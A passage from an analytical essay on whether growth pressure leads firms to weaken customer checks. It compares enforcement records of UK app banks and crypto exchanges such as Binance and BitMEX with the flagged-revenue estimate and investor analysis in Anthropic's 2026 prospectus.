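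Fines also come late. Monzo dropped its address check in early 2019 but was not fined for its failings until July 2025, when it had 13 million customers, according to Fortune (2025). Anyone who sold shares in between would have benefited from the growth without bearing any of the fine. N26's cap took effect within weeks, and the bank spent more than seven times as much on compliance in two years as it paid in fines. A limit on growth is probably a stronger deterrent than a fine for a company that investors value on its growth.

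Neither British bank had a daily share price when the FCA fined it, so nobody could see how investors reacted. A later funding round wouldn't have isolated the fine's effect either, because both banks had by then grown and repaired many of their controls.

### Companies missing from the records

Enforcement records contain only companies that a regulator investigated and punished, so they omit careful banks, whether those banks grew quickly, grew slowly or closed. Monzo's fine was the tenth in four years that the FCA had imposed on a bank for financial crime failings. More were likely to follow, because 75 of the regulator's 130 open cases in July 2025 concerned financial crime, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2025).

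If regulators inspect only fast-growing companies, their enforcement records can make weak checks look like a cause of growth when they aren't. Suppose 100 banks start up, half with strict checks and half with weak ones, and ten banks in each half grow quickly, so weak checks make no difference to growth. If the regulator inspects only the 20 fast-growing banks, it will punish the ten with weak checks, and its records will consist entirely of fast-growing banks with weak checks. Someone relying on these records could also miss a real effect. If strict checks drove away so many customers that careful banks failed, those banks wouldn't appear in the records either.

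The FCA's 2021 review of app-based and other new banks avoids part of this problem because it examined six of them, including Starling and Monzo. Most of the six didn't ask customers for details of their income and occupation, so this weakness extended beyond the two banks the FCA later fined. But the six already had more than 8 million customers between them, so the review leaves out any banks that failed because sign-up was too slow.

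The ideal comparison would be a bank that had strict checks from its first day and grew as fast as its rivals. Monzo is a partial substitute, because it restored the address check and added the fraud database in July 2020, then kept strengthening its controls. It gained about 109,000 customers a month on average from February 2018 to February 2022, about 123,000 a month over the next 13 months, and more than 180,000 a month from March 2023 to April 2025. In the meantime, it reviewed 217,000 existing customers and removed 44,163 of them, just under 1% of all its customers.

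When the FCA lifted the last restrictions on Monzo in February 2025, the bank had roughly twice as many customers as three years earlier. That growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that a fast-growing company must keep its checks weak to keep growing. Still, Monzo might have grown even faster with its old checks, and a well-known bank can probably ask more of its customers than a new one can. Its percentage growth also slowed, as it does at most companies that become large.

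## Enforcement records of crypto exchanges

Some of the largest crypto exchanges let people trade for years without proving who they were, then made identity checks compulsory. American authorities obtained internal messages from one of them, Binance, so researchers can compare its managers' reasons for avoiding the checks with its trading figures from before and after the change. Some exchanges had venture investors, while others belonged almost entirely to their founders, who had no funding round or tender offer to prepare for.

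### Trading volume and how exchanges faked it

An exchange charges a small percentage of each trade, so its revenue is roughly its trading volume times that percentage. Exchanges reported their volume continuously, but few published audited accounts. Outsiders therefore compared exchanges by volume, much as investors now compare AI companies by annualised revenue.

High volume also attracted customers, because it is easier to buy and sell where many others are trading. Websites such as CoinMarketCap ranked exchanges mostly by daily volume. An exchange could climb these rankings through wash trading, in which the same party is both buyer and seller, which raises volume without changing who owns the assets.

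*Crypto Wash Trading* (Cong, Li and colleagues, 2021) looked for signs of the practice in 448 million trades on 29 exchanges between July and November 2019. Three of the exchanges held a New York licence, which requires systems for identifying customers and preventing money laundering. The paper tested whether trade sizes followed three patterns common in genuine data. The first is that in many collections of numbers, about 30% begin with the digit 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. The second is that real trades bunch at round sizes, such as half a bitcoin, because people like round amounts. The third is how often very large trades occur. Only unlicensed exchanges showed abnormal patterns. The better-known unlicensed exchanges failed more than 20% of the tests, and the obscure ones failed more than 60%.

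Cong and colleagues estimated fake volume using the fact that programs generating fake trades rarely choose round sizes. Suppose licensed exchanges have $2 of unrounded trades for every $1 of round ones. If an unlicensed exchange reports $10 million of round trades and $90 million of unrounded ones, they would count $20 million of the unrounded trades as genuine and the other $70 million as fake. By this method, an average of 77.5% of volume on the unlicensed exchanges was fake.

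That figure could be too high for exchanges whose real customers often use automated trading programs. Binance, Huobi and OKEx (now OKX) failed only one or two tests each, yet the method classed more than half of their volume, on average, as fake. The study is more convincing as evidence that faking was widespread than as a measure of how much occurred on any one exchange.

One study found that faking 70% of its volume moved an exchange up 46 places in the rankings. This cost very little, because an exchange that trades with itself pays the fees to itself. An AI company can't inflate its revenue as cheaply, because someone has to pay the bill. Some ranking websites stopped relying only on volume after the study began to circulate.

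Fake volume can also hide how much trading an exchange loses when it adds an identity check. If half of the exchange's reported volume is fake and the check drives away a fifth of the real trading, reported volume falls by only 10%.

### Binance's email-only accounts

Changpeng Zhao founded Binance in 2017, and it soon became the world's largest crypto exchange. The most detailed account of its identity checks is the *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023) from FinCEN, the part of the US Treasury that enforces money-laundering rules. Binance admitted the facts set out in its criminal plea agreement but neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's other findings.

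From July 2017 until August 2021, customers could open a "Tier One" account at Binance with only an email address. They could trade one digital currency for another and withdraw just under two bitcoin a day, at times worth more than $130,000. By its own count, Binance had four times as many American users without identity documents on file as with them.

Binance's managers knew that criminals were using its email-only accounts. In August 2018 an outside firm told the chief compliance officer that a hacking group with more than $130 million in stolen funds seemed to be cashing out through Binance, in amounts just under the two-bitcoin limit. In March 2019 another firm warned that Binance couldn't screen customers for sanctions without at least their names. Binance kept the accounts for more than two years after that. Starling's staff, by contrast, fixed their sanctions-screening error soon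 after noticing it.

Zhao admitted he knew that identity checks would lead some customers not to use Binance, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*. Garland said in *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks* that senior managers had concluded that obeying American law would hold back Binance's profits, market share and trading volume. In a September 2019 chat, Zhao wrote that Binance would not have grown so big if it had blocked American users from the start, and that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission." The FCA did not quote anything this explicit from Monzo or Starling.

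### The customers Binance would not turn away

Binance's managers took their greatest risks for its biggest customers. In 2019, the large traders in its VIP programme produced between two-thirds and three-quarters of its trading revenue. American VIPs at times paid 15% to 20% of its transaction fees, and in October 2020 one of them accounted for 12% of trading on the exchange.

In June 2019 Binance announced it would block Americans from its main exchange and open a separate one for them. Its managers then reviewed the 22 most active American VIP customers and privately obtained new documents that named an offshore company as the customer. Staff encouraged other American VIPs to hide their location with a VPN. Zhao said the aim was to reduce Binance's own losses while keeping American regulators from troubling it. By late 2020 a senior manager had ordered the label "U.S." in the customer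 database changed to "UNKWN".

Unlike with the email-only accounts, Binance often knew who these customers were and helped them hide their identities. An AI company could similarly ask every customer for documents but still make exceptions for the few whose departure would visibly reduce its annualised revenue.

Staff also had growth targets. One employee's written objectives included adding an average of 400 customers a day through brokers and connecting at least 30 new brokers in a year, to help reach a trading-volume target. Some of these brokers opened accounts for clients whom Binance never identified. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that staff with targets like these will neglect screening, which was harder to measure. In their messages, managers gave revenue, growth and the importance of particular customers as their reasons, and did not mention investors.

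### After Binance made checks compulsory

Binance began requiring identity documents in August 2021, when it was already in trouble in several countries. Fortune (2021) reported in July that Thailand's securities regulator had filed a criminal complaint against it, and that Binance had temporarily suspended deposits from one of Europe's main payment networks. Zhao may therefore have accepted losing some customers to keep access to banks and whole countries.

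September was the first full month with the new rule. The table shows spot trading, or trades in the currencies themselves rather than in contracts based on their prices. The figures come from the data firm CryptoCompare, as reported in FinanceFeeds' *Binance ranks first in crypto spot volumes in September* and Mondo Visione's *CryptoCompare Exchange Review September 2021* (2021). The last row covers the exchanges CryptoCompare rated top-tier, which handled about 91% of all spot trading.

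| Exchange | Spot volume, September 2021 | Change from August |
|---|---|---|
| Binance | $828 billion | +10.2% |
| OKEx | $181 billion | +2.8% |
| Huobi | $168 billion | +1.3% |
| All top-tier exchanges | $2.5 trillion | +6.2% |

Finance Magnates' *Binance Trading Volumes Skyrocket in September despite Regulatory Tussles* puts Binance's volume slightly lower, at $789 billion, still far above the $454 billion it traded in July. Neither figure suggests that customers left.

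But the new rule did not yet apply to customers who already had email-only accounts. They could keep trading without documents until May 2022, so the September figures show only what happened when Binance stopped accepting new anonymous customers.

Trading figures for all of 2022 also cover time under the stricter rule. Binance's spot volume fell 45%, from more than $9.5 trillion in 2021 to about $5.2 trillion, but crypto trading was shrinking across the industry. FinCEN put Binance's share of trading on centralised exchanges at roughly half in 2021 and 60% in 2022. If those shares are right, its rivals' combined volume fell about 63%, from $9.5 trillion to $3.5 trillion.

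Binance could have gained market share for other reasons. It stopped charging fees on many bitcoin trades in July 2022, which would have raised its volume without raising its revenue, and its rival FTX collapsed that November. The figures therefore can't show that the checks didn't hurt Binance's business, but they make it very unlikely that the checks ruined it.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the users who left Binance. CoinDesk, citing an interview with Binance's investigators, reported that the exchange had lost 90% of its customers after introducing the checks. According to Forkast, Zhao called this a misquotation and said the figure concerned users from "one specific entity". He also said that Binance had spent more than $1 billion on compliance while its market share kept growing. Binance could have lost many small customers without losing much volume, because the VIPs did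 most of the trading.

Binance's share of bitcoin spot trading did later fall, from a peak of 77% to 27% in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Binance’s Grip on Crypto Loosens as Market Crash Rattles Faith* (2026). But Binance already required documents from every customer when its share peaked after the collapse of FTX, so the checks are unlikely to have caused the decline.

### BitMEX's decline

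BitMEX did much worse. It specialised in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of bitcoin or another currency. One measure of its market position is open interest, the total value of contracts that traders have not yet closed. In early September 2019 BitMEX had $1.3 billion of the $2.6 billion of open interest in bitcoin futures, or 50%. By 30 September 2020 it had $732 million of $3.7 billion, or 20%, according to CF Benchmarks' *Why Crypto shrugs off BitMEX’s Disintegration*.

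BitMEX announced mandatory identity checks in August 2020, about 11 months into that 13-month period. The Block's *Crypto derivatives exchange BitMEX is set to implement know-your-customer procedures* reported that BitMEX had already lost market share to newer exchanges without such checks, and that people in the industry thought the checks could speed up the loss.

Much of the loss seems to have come before 2020. The Block's *BitMEX's bitcoin balance has dropped more than 60% since March 2020* (2021), which used the same data provider as CF Benchmarks, reported that BitMEX's share fell 13% during 2020. If this means 13 percentage points, and BitMEX still had a 20% share at the end of the year, then it started 2020 with 33%. It would already have lost 17 of the 30 points by which its share had fallen by September 2020. If its share ended the year below 20%, it lost even more before 2020.

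The best evidence that the checks did BitMEX some harm comes from the six weeks after the announcement. CoinDesk (2020) reported that the exchange had just under $1 billion of open interest in mid-August, so it may have lost about a quarter of that by the end of September, before the American authorities charged it. But CoinDesk's figure may include contracts other than bitcoin futures, which would make the fall look larger than it was. The whole market was also quieter. Finance Magnates' dollar figures for September imply that total derivatives trading fell by about 11% from August.

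On 1 October 2020, the US government charged BitMEX and its founders with breaking financial rules, including those on money laundering. BitMEX then moved the deadline for customers to verify their identities from early February 2021 to 5 November, CoinDesk reported. From then on, the effects of the identity checks are hard to separate from those of the charges. A customer who withdrew money that autumn may have disliked showing a passport or feared that the authorities would freeze the exchange's assets.

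By mid-January 2021 BitMEX held 62% less bitcoin than in March 2020. The Block attributed the drop mainly to the March 2020 market crash and the October charges, and noted that the identity checks had also affected BitMEX's web traffic.

Ben Radclyffe, the commercial director of BitMEX's parent company, had told CoinDesk that some traders might leave at first, but that the checks should increase trading in the longer term. BitMEX never regained its position. It stopped accepting new customers in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *BitMEX Announces Plans to Shutter 12-Year-Old Crypto Exchange* (2026). It closed on 23 September after looking for a buyer for several years, according to EconoTimes's *BitMEX Ends Exchange Operations Following Unsuccessful Buyer Search* (2026). The checks probably didn't cause the closure, since BitMEX ran for almost six years after introducing them, although losing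 customers in 2020 can't have helped.

### Exchanges that still asked for nothing

After Binance began requiring identity checks, customers who refused them could still trade anonymously on KuCoin, another large exchange, for about two years. KuCoin did not make the checks compulsory until 2023. In 2025, KuCoin and OKX both pleaded guilty in the United States to running unlicensed money-transmitting businesses.

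These cases show that customers could move to other exchanges, but not how many did. If many customers had left Binance for OKX in September 2021, OKX should have grown faster than the top-tier exchanges as a group, but it grew more slowly. BitMEX fits the idea of displacement better, but its rivals were already winning customers before it asked anyone for documents, perhaps because they had better products or lower fees.

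### Coinbase's unread alerts

Coinbase, an American exchange with a New York licence, had early backing from venture capital firms and listed on Nasdaq in April 2021. Cong and colleagues found no sign of fake trading in 2019 on the licensed exchanges, including Coinbase. However, Coinbase paid a fine before its listing over wash trading several years earlier.

In January 2023 Coinbase agreed to a $100 million settlement with New York's financial regulator. Half was a penalty, and Coinbase had to spend the other half on compliance. The regulator found that Coinbase had treated the checks on new customers as a "simple check-the-box exercise", according to King & Spalding's *AML Enforcement in 2023*. Coinbase had also fallen behind on alerts from its monitoring system. More than 100,000 were waiting for review, and more than 14,000 customers needed closer investigation.

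Coinbase seems to have built up this backlog because, like Monzo, it grew faster than the teams that were supposed to monitor its customers. A wish to avoid friction explains the backlog poorly, since reviewing an alert takes staff time but most honest customers never notice it. Hiring too few reviewers raises profit but not revenue, so a revenue multiple doesn't explain the backlog either.

Coinbase's superficial checks on new customers fit the hypothesis better, because outsiders could see that it asked for documents but not how carefully staff examined them. An investor comparing exchanges in 2021 would have put Coinbase among the careful ones, and it was more careful than Binance.

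### Penalties and the 2025 pardons

Binance's punishment was far larger relative to its gains than those of the British banks. In November 2023 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government’s Memorandum Regarding Plea Proceedings* (2023) divides into $1.6 billion for fees it collected from American users, $0.9 billion for trades it caused between users in America and Iran, and a $1.8 billion fine. Zhao resigned, agreed to a $50 million fine and later served four months in prison.

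The penalty was about 2.7 times the fees from American users. A manager who knew its size in advance and counted only those fees as the gain would have expected to profit from breaking the law only if the chance of punishment was below 37% (1.6/4.3). The real gain was probably larger, because American traders made the exchange more attractive to everyone else.

Fear of punishment had a limited effect on Binance in October 2020. Just after BitMEX was charged that month, an employee asked Binance's chief compliance officer to exempt a large American trading firm from part of the identity check. The officer replied that "the Bitmex incident has made management more cautious" and asked whether the business team still wanted to go ahead. He approved the exemption the same day.

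In March 2025 President Trump pardoned BitMEX's founders, who had pleaded guilty in 2022. He also pardoned the company, which a court had fined $100 million two months earlier. In October 2025 he pardoned Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, who had already served his sentence. The pardon did not cancel Binance's penalty.

The pardons came years after the exchanges had avoided identity checks, so they can't explain the managers' decisions then, but they could affect later ones. In the example above, if a manager believes there is a one in ten chance that a president will cancel the penalty, breaking the law is profitable when the chance of punishment is below about 41%, instead of 37%. If the chance of a pardon is one in two, the threshold rises to 75%.

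An even chance of a pardon is surely too high an estimate for most companies. A president can pardon only federal crimes, so a pardon would not have spared Coinbase its settlement with New York. It also would not require a foreign regulator to license an exchange or a bank to serve it. The pardons probably matter most to founders who fear prison or a criminal record more than a fine their company can afford.

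### Exchanges with and without outside investors

Binance kept its lead after adopting identity checks. Coinbase asked for documents from early on and still grew large enough to go public. BitMEX is the only one of these exchanges that might have failed because of its checks, and it had already lost much of its market share. These records would omit small exchanges that introduced checks and then closed, just as the FCA's records omit careful banks that failed.

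The exchanges' owners differed more than their behaviour did.

| Exchange | Main owners when its checks were weak | When it required identity documents |
|---|---|---|
| Binance | Zhao | August 2021 for new customers, May 2022 for all |
| BitMEX | Its founders | November 2020 |
| KuCoin | Founders and venture investors | 2023 |
| Coinbase | Venture investors, then public shareholders | From early on, but with superficial checks |

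Zhao owned Binance and didn't need to impress investors before a funding round. Binance didn't take what it called its first institutional investment, $2 billion from the Abu Dhabi firm MGX, until March 2025. The fees were enough of a motive for him to avoid identity checks for four years, a choice he explained in terms of size and revenue.

Binance had sold a digital token, BNB, to the public in 2017, and the token's price depended partly on how well traders expected the exchange to do. Zhao therefore had a market price to worry about even without outside shareholders. BitMEX is a clearer example because it had no token of its own while it was avoiding checks, and its founders still didn't require identification until American authorities were investigating them.

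Venture investors didn't reliably make exchanges stricter or laxer about checking customers. KuCoin raised $150 million at a $10 billion valuation in May 2022, while it still let customers trade anonymously. Its investors evidently tolerated this, though they may not have encouraged it. Coinbase also had venture investors but was much stricter. Where an exchange operated seems to have mattered more than who owned it. Coinbase was based in the United States and needed a licence to serve New Yorkers, while the other three operated from abroad and tightened their checks only under growing pressure from regulators.

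A company can have a strong reason to avoid identity checks without being valued on a revenue multiple. A multiple could add to that reason, but these exchanges are poor evidence of that effect, because a company that asks only for an email address has almost no check left to weaken, whatever its investors want.

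## What AI companies and analysts tell investors about safeguards

Anthropic estimated in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, that flagged revenue, which came from customers who broke its rules, made up 5% to 7% of its total revenue in the first nine months of the year. It also warned that stricter enforcement could slow its growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026).

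Anthropic's managers therefore expect this safeguard to reduce sales. The estimate doesn't show whether they also expect investors to lower the company's valuation because of it.

### Who the flagged customers are

Anthropic didn't name the customers but said they had broken its usage policies or commercial terms. The estimate covers what they paid before Anthropic limited or ended their access.

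According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), its safeguards team enforces the usage policy, separate terms for consumers and businesses, and a policy on which regions the company serves. One customer might break these rules by using Claude to write phishing emails, and another by doing ordinary programming from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Cutting off the programmer may protect nobody, so revenue from flagged customers is a better guide to what enforcement could cost than to how much harm customers do.

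Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. That total doesn't show how much revenue the banned accounts brought in, because a free account and a company spending millions each count as one.

Some of this revenue is unavoidable because Anthropic records revenue as it provides the service, and a customer can spend for some time before anyone notices a violation. Anthropic called this delay common across the industry. It expanded its detection and enforcement systems in August and September 2026 and expects the flagged share to shrink. But it warned that some users could get around the safeguards or return through new accounts, as 294 of Starling's former customers did.

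The dates don't fit the hypothesis well. Anthropic tightened enforcement two or three months before its listing, when a company worried about its revenue multiple would be expected to wait until afterward. But it didn't give up much of the revenue in its prospectus, because it had already earned about 65% of the nine-month total by the end of July. The listing may even have prompted the change, since a company about to have public shareholders has good reason to deal with violations it already knows about.

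### What the flagged revenue is worth

Anthropic amended its filing on 2 November to add third-quarter results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports revenue of $33.242 billion for the nine months and $16.956 billion for the third quarter. The table applies Anthropic's percentages to both periods, then values the annualised figure at 20 times revenue.

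| Basis | Total | 5% of total | 7% of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first nine months of 2026 | $33.2 billion | $1.7 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Third-quarter revenue times four | $67.8 billion | $3.4 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Value at 20 times annualised revenue | $1,356 billion | $68 billion | $95 billion |

If Anthropic lost all this revenue and replaced none of it, and investors kept the multiple at 20, its valuation would fall by between $68 billion and $95 billion. The multiple would have to rise to between 21.1 and 21.5 to offset the loss.

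Those figures are an upper bound on the loss from the customers Anthropic has identified, not a forecast. They count everything those customers paid, although Anthropic only limited the access of some of them. A large firm with one offending team might lose that team's access and keep paying for everyone else's.

Some of the revenue may also have disappeared before the end of September. If flagged customers supplied 6% of revenue over the nine months, but stricter enforcement had cut their share to 4% in the third quarter, they would have supplied about 8% in the first half of the year. The revenue still at risk would be $2.7 billion a year, worth $54 billion at a multiple of 20, whereas the nine-month average implies $81 billion.

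Anthropic arranges long-term computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, and it buys more expensive short-term capacity when it needs more. Nolan reports that Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly on this short-term capacity. While computing capacity is short, refusing a customer either frees capacity for another or lets Anthropic buy less short-term capacity, so refusing some customers could have raised profit.

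A fall in demand would reverse this. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, while its customers can leave at any time. Anthropic would still have to pay for idle data centres, so it would save little by refusing a customer, and its managers would have more reason to tolerate a suspicious one.

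The upper bound also leaves out two possible costs. Better monitoring could uncover rule-breakers whom Anthropic hasn't yet noticed, which would raise the estimate. Stricter checks could put off honest customers, as card checks seem to have done in Italy.

Even so, enforcement explains little of Anthropic's recent slowdown. Its revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. If growth had stayed at 144%, third-quarter revenue would have been $28.2 billion, which is $11.2 billion more than it was. Flagged customers paid at most $2.3 billion over the first nine months of the year. Even if Anthropic had refused customers worth 7% of its revenue from July 1 and replaced none of them, its third-quarter growth without enforcement would have been only about 58%.

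### Limits on new models and on how customers use them

Safeguards that hold back a new model could cost a company far more than cutting off customers who break the rules. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better ones. If so, a safeguard that delays one model could also delay its successors. The immediate loss of sales could be large too. If a company's newest models supplied half its revenue, a safeguard that cut their sales by a fifth would cost it 10% of its revenue, whereas Anthropic's flagged customers supplied at most 7%. Anthropic's data-retention rule for its strongest models, also discussed in the S-1, is a safeguard of this kind.

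Anthropic expects some limits to come from governments. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarises its warnings that new American rules could stop it from serving customers linked to China or require it to control access more tightly, which would shrink its market. Anthropic also warned that stricter regulation in the West could help competitors in less regulated countries grow faster. In the example of companies A and B, these competitors correspond to the third supplier, which the rule doesn't cover.

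Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic won't unilaterally slow its development of frontier models. The company will accept outside evaluators working inside it, but it wants any further measures to apply to the whole industry. This position is consistent with believing that a safeguard is worthwhile only if rivals must adopt it too, but also with simply preferring not to slow down.

Anthropic has lost a very large customer over limits on how its models may be used. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The Department of War also designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district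 court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

Anthropic told investors that this dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo buying its products, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. It was still fighting the government in court when it filed. Its managers were evidently willing to keep at least one usage limit that lost the company sales and might frighten investors. But the dispute was public and concerned a principle, so Anthropic could have lost staff and customers who admired its position if it had given way. Managers might be less willing to defend an obscure threshold for closing suspicious accounts.

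### How much a risk warning reveals

About 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages describe risks, according to Nolan. Shareholders can sue over material risks that a prospectus leaves out, so lawyers tend to include almost anything that might go wrong. A statement that enforcement could reduce growth is therefore weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks this is.

The website The State of AI draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same liability. Anthropic used to have little to lose by talking about catastrophic risk, and doing so even helped its brand, but in a prospectus the company makes a legal representation to people deciding whether to buy its shares. That is a good reason to believe that Anthropic takes the listed risks seriously, though a weaker reason to think they will happen, because a company seldom gets into trouble for warning about something that never happens.

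The 5% to 7% estimate deserves more trust than the warnings around it. A high figure could frighten buyers and a low one could lead to a lawsuit, so Anthropic had reasons not to overstate or understate it by much. Its statement that the whole industry is equally slow to catch rule-breakers is harder to rely on, because it makes Anthropic look better and Anthropic gives no figures from other companies.

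Publishing the estimate could also weaken the pressure Stein described, by helping investors distinguish sales lost to enforcement from sales lost to a rival. But Anthropic didn't say how much revenue it expects to lose or when. Without regular updates to the flagged share, its managers could blame any disappointing quarter on enforcement, and investors would have little reason to believe them.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic used the S-1 to play down the danger of AI and its willingness to pay for safety, because it wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, Anthropic's managers expected investors to dislike expensive safeguards, as the third link in the chain requires. He is judging tone, though, and other readers could disagree.

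### Other AI companies' filings

Comparing Anthropic's flagged revenue with OpenAI's would show whether Anthropic's is unusual. But OpenAI submitted its own S-1 confidentially on 8 June 2026, according to Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, which lets the regulator comment on a draft before the public can see it.

Rolfes expected each company's disclosures to affect the price of the other, and his example was gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. If Anthropic reported 44% and OpenAI 25%, investors might decide that Anthropic was the better business, or that its margin was too high to last. Flagged revenue could have a similar effect. If OpenAI reported that 2% of its revenue was flagged, investors might think it had better customers than Anthropic, or that it had looked for rule-breakers less carefully. A company that monitors its customers closely will find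 more violations, so publishing the figure could make it look worse than a company that monitors them less.

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, published a prospectus before its listing in June 2026. Its investors had less reason to care about flagged AI revenue, because Rolfes puts xAI at $250 billion of a combined valuation of about $1.25 trillion, with annualised revenue of only $3.2 billion. If 7% of that revenue came from rule-breakers, it would account for $17.5 billion of valuation at xAI's multiple of 78, or 1.4% of the whole company. Rolfes gave more weight to the prospectus's disclosure that Anthropic is contracted to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity than to anything else in it. That amounts to $15 billion a year, almost five times xAI's annualised revenue.

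The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both were much smaller than Anthropic, and their prospectuses predate the months that Anthropic's estimate covers, so they would be a poor comparison even if the prospectuses contained similar figures.

### What analysts score

In the same June 2026 note, Rolfes scored Anthropic on PitchBook's scale for the quality of AI businesses. The scale has five parts, none of which is safety.

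| Part of the score | Weight | Anthropic's score out of 10 | What Rolfes considers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue quality | 25% | 9.2 | Share of business customers, number of large accounts, growth in existing customers' spending |
| Capital efficiency | 20% | 6.5 | Annualised revenue for each dollar raised from investors |
| Governance optionality | 20% | 8.0 | Company structure, founder control, status of Anthropic's trust |
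| Moat durability | 20% | 9.0 | Lead in coding, difficulty of switching to a rival |
| Compute independence | 15% | 8.0 | Security and cost of computing supply |

Anthropic's total was 8.2, compared with 4.8 for OpenAI. A safeguard can still raise or lower the score through the other measures. Business customers supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue. If an identity check cut revenue from other customers by a quarter without driving away any business customers, total revenue would fall by 5%, but the business share would rise to 84%. Capital efficiency would get slightly worse, while revenue quality might improve.

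Cutting off business customers would do more damage. Rolfes estimates that Anthropic's existing customers spend 140% of what they spent a year earlier, after accounting for those who leave. If Anthropic dropped customers who had supplied 7% of the earlier spending, and their spending had grown like the rest, the figure would fall to about 130%. Rolfes said he would lower the revenue score materially if that figure, excluding Google and Amazon, fell below 120%. With those two included, Anthropic would have to drop customers who had supplied about 14% of the earlier spending to reach 120%.

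In the governance score, Rolfes treated Anthropic's public-benefit duties and its trust mainly as uncertainties for shareholders. He asked whether they would delay the listing, limit shareholders' rights or reduce the company's flexibility afterwards. He still gave Anthropic a fairly high mark, partly because its structure was simpler than OpenAI's. Companies earn no credit in this part of the score for using their governance to protect the public.

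High scores didn't lead to high valuations, either. Investors valued OpenAI at $177.5 billion per quality point and Anthropic at $117.7 billion, and Rolfes concluded that one of them must be mispriced. The scorecard shows what one research firm considers important, and investors may well care about other things.

Rolfes also went well beyond a revenue multiple by working backwards from the $965 billion valuation. He found that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with a gross margin of 40% to 50%. He estimated that a fair valuation would be 70% to 81% lower if the margin fell below 35%. An investor using this method will worry much more about the cost of serving customers than about losing 5% of them.

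Such an investor would also care which customers a safeguard drives away. Rolfes thought that high-volume customers who connect their own software to Claude might yield a gross margin of 15% to 25%, while light subscribers might yield more than 60%. Suppose Anthropic has $100 of revenue and $44 of gross profit. A usage cap that loses $5 of revenue from high-volume customers with a 20% margin reduces gross profit by $1 and raises the overall margin to 45.3%. An identity check that loses $5 of revenue from light subscribers with a 60% margin reduces gross profit by $3 and lowers the overall margin to 43.2%. Under a simple revenue multiple, either safeguard would reduce Anthropic's valuation by the same amount.

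In an interview before the listing for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes said that a failure of an AI agent could lead to legal liability, tighter regulation and a loss of trust among business customers. He then advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards might slow product releases or limit how much Anthropic could earn from its most capable models. He therefore saw risks in both weak and strong safeguards, as an investor using the formula V = M × R should, but he didn't estimate the financial cost of either.

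In *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, the research firm Forrester predicts that the listing will increase tension between the financial progress investors demand and the things business customers care about, such as cost and trust. It expects the effects to appear in Anthropic's prices, packages and priorities. Forrester advises those customers, and its forecast doesn't mention any particular safeguard.

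### Whether investors and customers pay for safety

Rolfes told Morningstar that safety is central to Anthropic's brand, which may help it attract business customers. Its sales are consistent with this, as more than 1,000 companies were paying it over $1 million a year by June 2026, twice as many as two months earlier. But Rolfes attributed its strong position mainly to its lead in coding and to how deeply customers had built Claude into their work. The sales figures include customers who chose Claude for programming, whether or not Anthropic's safety reputation mattered to them. Contracts in which customers paid more for stricter safeguards would be better evidence, as would a comparison of buyers choosing between two equally capable models.

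Trust is probably more important in banking and healthcare, where Rolfes thought Anthropic still had to turn existing relationships into large, repeatable sales. These customers could reward a supplier for keeping criminals off its service, but could also be the first to object if it wanted to keep their data.

Share prices are little help in judging whether investors discounted flagged revenue. Mowshowitz reported on 28 October that prediction markets' estimate of Anthropic's value had fallen by about 4% on news of its third-quarter revenue. The S-1 had appeared two days earlier, so the fall might partly be a reaction to the flagged revenue. Mowshowitz linked the fall to slower growth and thought it was small because people already knew Anthropic's quarter had been difficult.

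Anthropic had reportedly hoped to list at $2 trillion, according to Morningstar, and it listed at about $1.5 trillion. By then investors knew about the flagged revenue, but also about the slower growth and the operating loss. At a fixed multiple, losing 5% to 7% of revenue would lower the valuation by the same percentage, far less than the 25% gap.

The offer still priced above its planned range. Stan reports that the shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, while American stock indexes were at seven-month lows. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Needham, an investment bank, started its coverage with a buy recommendation and a target of $150 a share, 81% above the offer price. The disclosure clearly didn't put buyers off, but they might have paid more without it. If they had left out all the flagged revenue and applied the same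 multiple to the rest, the price would have been $4 to $6 lower. The shares rose about $14 above the offer price on the first day, so a discount of that size would be impossible to detect.

### Votes, the trust and employees' shares

A single Class F share, which carries no right to profits, gives Anthropic's founders the voting majority that protects them from losing their jobs over a bad quarter. They can therefore sell their ordinary shares without giving up control.

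The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a further protection. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The people who choose most of the board therefore don't gain when the share price rises, and the board could support a chief executive who accepted lower sales in return for stricter screening.

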